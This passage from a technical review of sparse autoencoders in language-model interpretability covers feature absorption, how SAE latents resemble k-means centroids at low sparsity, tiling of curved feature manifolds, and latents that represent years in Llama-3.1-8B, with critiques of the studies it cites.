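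They did not measure how close the columns came to the averages of their activating examples, or how the spread of activation sizes changed with s. None of the other studies discussed below measured either of these across s. For language models, the evidence therefore shows that columns become more alike at low s, but does not directly show that they become cluster averages.

Most public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that 200 to 250 would be right for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that most SAEs in use mix features, and suspect that this contributes to the poor steering results described in the last section. Amplifying a mixed column could add several features that never occur together, though they did not test this explanation. The estimate of 200 to 250 may not apply to SAEs of other sizes, since the best s fell from 11 to 7.6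 when there were only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features. Even at 7.6, the columns mixed features because K was too small.

### Merging features without losing accuracy

An SAE can also merge features when s is large enough to represent them separately. Suppose a feature a means "animal", a perpendicular feature d means "dog", and each data point is a + d for a dog and a for any other animal. The columns a and d reproduce both points but use two active latents for dogs. The columns a and a + d reproduce them with one active latent each. Any preference for sparse codes therefore favours the second pair, which are the k-means centroids.

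Researchers call this feature absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as an SAE improving its sparsity by mixing features that form a hierarchy. A numerical example in their proof uses the same kind of data: a and a + d each occur in 40% of cases, and one latent is active. They fix the second column at d, although d never occurs alone, and show that mixing some of d into the first column lowers the expected error from 0.40 to 0.15. If they had let the second column become a + d, the error would have been zero.

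A preference for sparse codes can favour combined latents even when the features form no hierarchy, as in the earlier example of a dedicated column for u + v. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of coloured shapes. Even if colour and shape are independent, an SAE with enough latents can make its codes sparser by learning a "blue square" latent, because one active latent then replaces two.

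The same paper reports signs of such merging in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Replacing groups of latents in a smaller SAE with similar latents from a larger one lowered both the error and the number of active latents, on average. Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as one would expect if they were combinations of those latents. A second SAE, trained on the decoder columns of the first, broke a column for "Einstein" into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

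So K matters as well as s. When both are small, the columns must blend features that merely tend to occur together. If K is large, an SAE can have a separate column for each common combination of features, and each of these columns can be an accurate average of a narrow cluster.

### SAEs as clustering methods

Some researchers have used SAEs to find clusters. In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs with s = 1 and one latent per group on points in the plane that formed 5 to 18 visible groups. The SAEs received each point as a list of 100 numbers measuring how close it lay to 100 reference points, rather than as two coordinates. Points in different groups are close to different reference points, so this turns differences in position into differences in direction.

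For data with five or ten round or oval groups, the SAEs typically recovered the groups almost perfectly. They struggled with a grid of 18 groups, and they cut discs with attached rods in the wrong place. Assigning points by the decoder weights instead of the encoder weights, and using more reference points and a different distance scale, gave good results on the grid too. This fits the earlier finding that the transposed decoder is the best possible encoder at s = 1. The latents' activations were largest near the middle of each group, so they were not constant within a group as k-means coefficients are.

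These results depend on the choice of representation, and the experimenter asked whether that choice alone explained them. He could have answered this by comparing the SAEs with k-means on the same 100 numbers, but he didn't.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used SAEs to cluster activations from language models that reason step by step before answering (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026). They averaged the activations over each sentence of the reasoning and trained TopK SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on these averages. They kept s low because they expected each sentence to be characterised by one to three kinds of reasoning. A language model then named each latent based on sentences that activated it. They call the method subspace clustering because each sentence can combine a few directions instead of being assigned to a single centroid.

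Venhoff and colleagues scored how distinct, consistent and complete the categories were, and the scores levelled off at about 10 to 20 latents. The categories were also stable across random seeds. When the researchers trained an SAE with 15 latents five times and paired the columns between runs, an average of 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.7, compared with about 30% in an earlier study of large SAEs. Having few latents probably explains much of this difference. Venhoff and colleagues don't report whether k-means with 15 clusters would be equally stable.

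When they needed a single label for a token, they took the latent with the highest activation, as clustering by direction would. To steer the model, they trained a separate set of vectors instead of using the decoder columns, reasoning that an SAE finds directions that explain variance, which need not affect behaviour. A latent can therefore represent a useful category even if its decoder column does not produce the corresponding behaviour.

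### Covering a curved surface with patches

Latents can come to resemble centroids without merging any features. Suppose a single feature takes values around a circle of radius 1, as representations of the days of the week roughly do. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, reproduce every point with at most two active. If only one may be active, the best solution spaces the latents' directions evenly around the circle, so that each latent covers an arc. The mean squared error is then 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24.

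With 24 columns, each one points at the average of the data on its arc. Its activation varies only between 0.99 and 1, and its cosine with the neighbouring columns is 0.97. The latents are almost exactly k-means centroids, an arrangement researchers call tiling.

A penalty on the total size of the codes can produce tiling even when several latents are allowed to be active. On the circle, the coefficients for the two axes add up to 1.27 on average, while a point close to its own column needs a coefficient of only about 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with such a penalty on a circle. As they added latents, each covered a shorter arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly for dozens of latents. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it kept falling for at least 10,000.

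Michaud and colleagues were concerned that tiling might use up latents that could represent rarer features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that an SAE finds grows in proportion to K. If β is smaller, it grows only as

K^((1+β)/(1+α)).

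They measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. Their rough estimates of α for language models range from 0.07 to 0.7, depending on the method. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.5, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would find only about 25 times as many features.

But tiling largely disappeared when they let the points' lengths vary between 0.5 and 2. The loss then levelled off once there were about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic because a feature can be present more or less strongly. They call this result probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

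The argument may not extend to TopK. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU, whose fixed thresholds make a latent's region depend on a point's length. A threshold that restricts a latent to a 15° arc at length 1 lets it cover about 120° at length 2 and nothing at length 0.5. Under TopK with s = 1, the region does not depend on length, so tiling remains possible.

### From tiling to shared directions

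The effect of s on curved surfaces is the subject of a synthetic study in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities. They created 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and placed them in 128 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of points from a few of the shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at different values of s and found three regimes:

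- At low s, different latents represent different parts of a shape, which the paper calls shattering.
- At intermediate s, a small fixed group of latents represents the whole shape, like a set of coordinate axes. This worked best near s = 4.
- At high s, many redundant latents are active for each point, and no small group accounts for the shape. The paper calls this dilution.

The move from a fixed group to shattering is what we would expect if latents became more like centroids as s fell. A circle alone needs two active latents at most points, so a fixed group cannot represent it accurately at s = 1. But the paper describes the latents at low s inconsistently. The text defines shattering as latents dividing up a shape with almost no overlap, while a figure caption calls the low-s latents "broadly shared". If the caption is right, at least some of these latents mix different shapes instead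 of each covering a patch of one.

The same researchers examined SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B with s set to 64, 128 or 256. For concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, the fit kept improving well past the number of latents a fixed group would need, so they place these SAEs in the dilution regime. Individual latents still responded to particular regions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat, active at opposite ends of the temperature curve. Latents can therefore be local even at s = 64. The study included no SAEs with lower s on real activations, so it did not test whether latents become more local as s falls.

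The shape of the activations seems to affect how well SAEs fit. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) compared 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Across layers, differences in how the SAEs' error falls with K and s correlated with the dimension and curvature of the activations. This correlation doesn't show whether the latents tile.

Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling more directly, by checking for latents whose columns point in almost the same direction. Few latents in the Gemma-2-2B SAEs they examined had very close neighbours, though in some SAEs between 10 and 100 had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they investigated further, that neighbour was never active, so these pairs were not dividing up a surface. However, the search could miss tiling in several dimensions, where neighbouring patches can be further apart.

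*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tests whether groups of latents have a joint meaning. Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for groups whose combined output fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape could represent the model's uncertainty between several possibilities, with a point's position giving the probability of each, or it could be an artefact of latents that each cover a different region. Levinson reasoned that if it were an artefact, the best single latent would predict the next token as well as the position within the shape does.

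Of 13 candidate groups, position was the better predictor for three near the corners and for four in the interior. Two groups passed both tests, so five passed at least one. None of the three control groups, made from randomly chosen latents, passed either. (One table caption says that a control group passed, but the numbers in the table agree with the text.)

The eight groups that failed could be cases of tiling, but passing does not rule out tiling. When latents cover neighbouring patches, their combined activity can locate a point more precisely than any single latent can. Position also had an advantage because it consists of at least two independent numbers, while each latent supplies one. A fairer comparison would predict the next token from all the latents in the group together.

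### Latents that vary in size and combine freely

Some SAE latents do more than label a cluster. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of latents that respond to years change smoothly as the year changes, so their sizes carry information about the year that a one-hot code would discard. This is evidence against k-means, but not against clustering by direction, where an activation can also shrink gradually towards the edge of a cluster. The stronger evidence against clustering is that several of these latents are active for the same year and represent it together.

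Latents also combine to represent years. Most of the SAEs in the Goodfire study had latents for the last digit of the year, active once every ten years, and other latents that carried information about the decade. Ideally, 20 such latents could replace 100 centroids for the years of a century. An SAE can use this code only if it can activate a digit latent and a decade latent at once, which these SAEs could do because they had at least 64 active latents per token. At s = 1, a single column would have to represent both the digit and the decade.
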